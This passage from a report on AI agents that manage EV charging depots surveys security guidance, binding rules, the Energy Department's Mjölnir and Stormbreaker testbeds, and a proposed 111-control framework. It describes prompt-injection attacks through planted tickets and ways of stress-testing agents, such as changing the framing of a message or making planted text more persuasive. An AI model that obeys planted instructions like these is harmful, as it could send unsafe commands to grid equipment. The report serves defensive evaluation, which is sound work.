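Giving the agent a separate identity would help an investigator tell whether the agent, a dispatcher or an intruder raised a charger's power. Other sensors help only if the attacker hasn't compromised them too. The agencies recommend testing on separate equipment before live use, but they publish no test results and set no pass mark for resistance to injection.

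### Binding rules and technical standards

German, Dutch and British agencies took part in the guidance, so it is European as well as American. CISA and its partners also point operators to specifications from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, including baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. These specifications bind an operator only if a law or contract requires them. The agencies say that international AI standards mostly address ordinary computer systems, so an operator has to judge how well they fit physical equipment.

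Some general cybersecurity rules are binding. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces Critical Infrastructure Protection standards for companies that run the high-voltage grid, but the standards mostly exclude the local networks that serve charging depots. The European Union's NIS2 Directive, which member states apply through national law, requires larger charge-point operators and aggregators to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents to national authorities. Those authorities don't have to publish the reports, so a confirmed prompt injection could be reported without becoming public.

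### The Energy Department's testbeds

The US Department of Energy has developed two testing platforms with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It announced one of them, Mjölnir, on April 14, 2026, in *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). CESER is the department's cybersecurity and emergency-response office. Utilities, suppliers and researchers can upload a model used for energy operations and run attacks on it. The platform measures how easily an attacker can make the model behave incorrectly or reveal private data, so users can compare models.

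An operator who rents a model usually has no copy to upload, and a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools. Stormbreaker, which followed on July 16, addresses this dependence on instructions and tools. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), it tests LLMs and agents in power-system and industrial settings.

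The first, configuration transfer, changes one or more parts of the set-up and measures the effect. This is useful because such changes can matter: in Habdank's life-support test, changing the description of a message feed changed the outcome. A depot could run the same comparison by presenting a planted ticket first as an instruction from the operator and then as a note from a contractor.

The second, limit discovery, makes a task harder until the model fails. For a charging agent, a tester could add more vans, shorten the time available or make the planted text more persuasive. This could show how difficult a task the agent can handle, whereas a fixed test shows only whether it passes. The department also intends Stormbreaker to measure how well AI could assist attackers, so its results may not concern prompt injection.

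Neither announcement requires anyone to use the testbeds, and neither includes test results. A depot operator choosing an agent can learn from other companies' tests only if those companies publish their results.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, scheduled a public workshop on AI in the electricity system for October 26, 2026. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) describes the approach of Saman Zonouz, who was to lead the workshop's cybersecurity session. His laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can mislead AI systems. He argues for a grid that keeps operating safely when an AI system fails or is compromised, because no AI system can be made immune to both.

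### A proposed set of 111 controls

*Unified by Design* argues that utilities need common security standards before they can take responsibility for what agents do. One existing proposal for the electricity sector, the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), sets out 111 controls, which are safeguards or procedures that an organisation can adopt and audit. Its developers published it on SSRN, a website for sharing research papers.

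The Center for International AI Governance and Innovation, whose founder helped develop the framework, says the framework maps to four existing sources. These are MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI; the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework; the NERC standards; and ISA/IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. The mapping could save a utility from auditing the same safeguard several times.

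The framework is a proposal, so no utility has to adopt it, and its link to the NERC standards doesn't make its other controls binding. A mapping shows only that a control corresponds to an existing requirement. To test whether the controls reduce the risk of injection, researchers would have to attack the same agent with and without them and compare the commands that reach the equipment.
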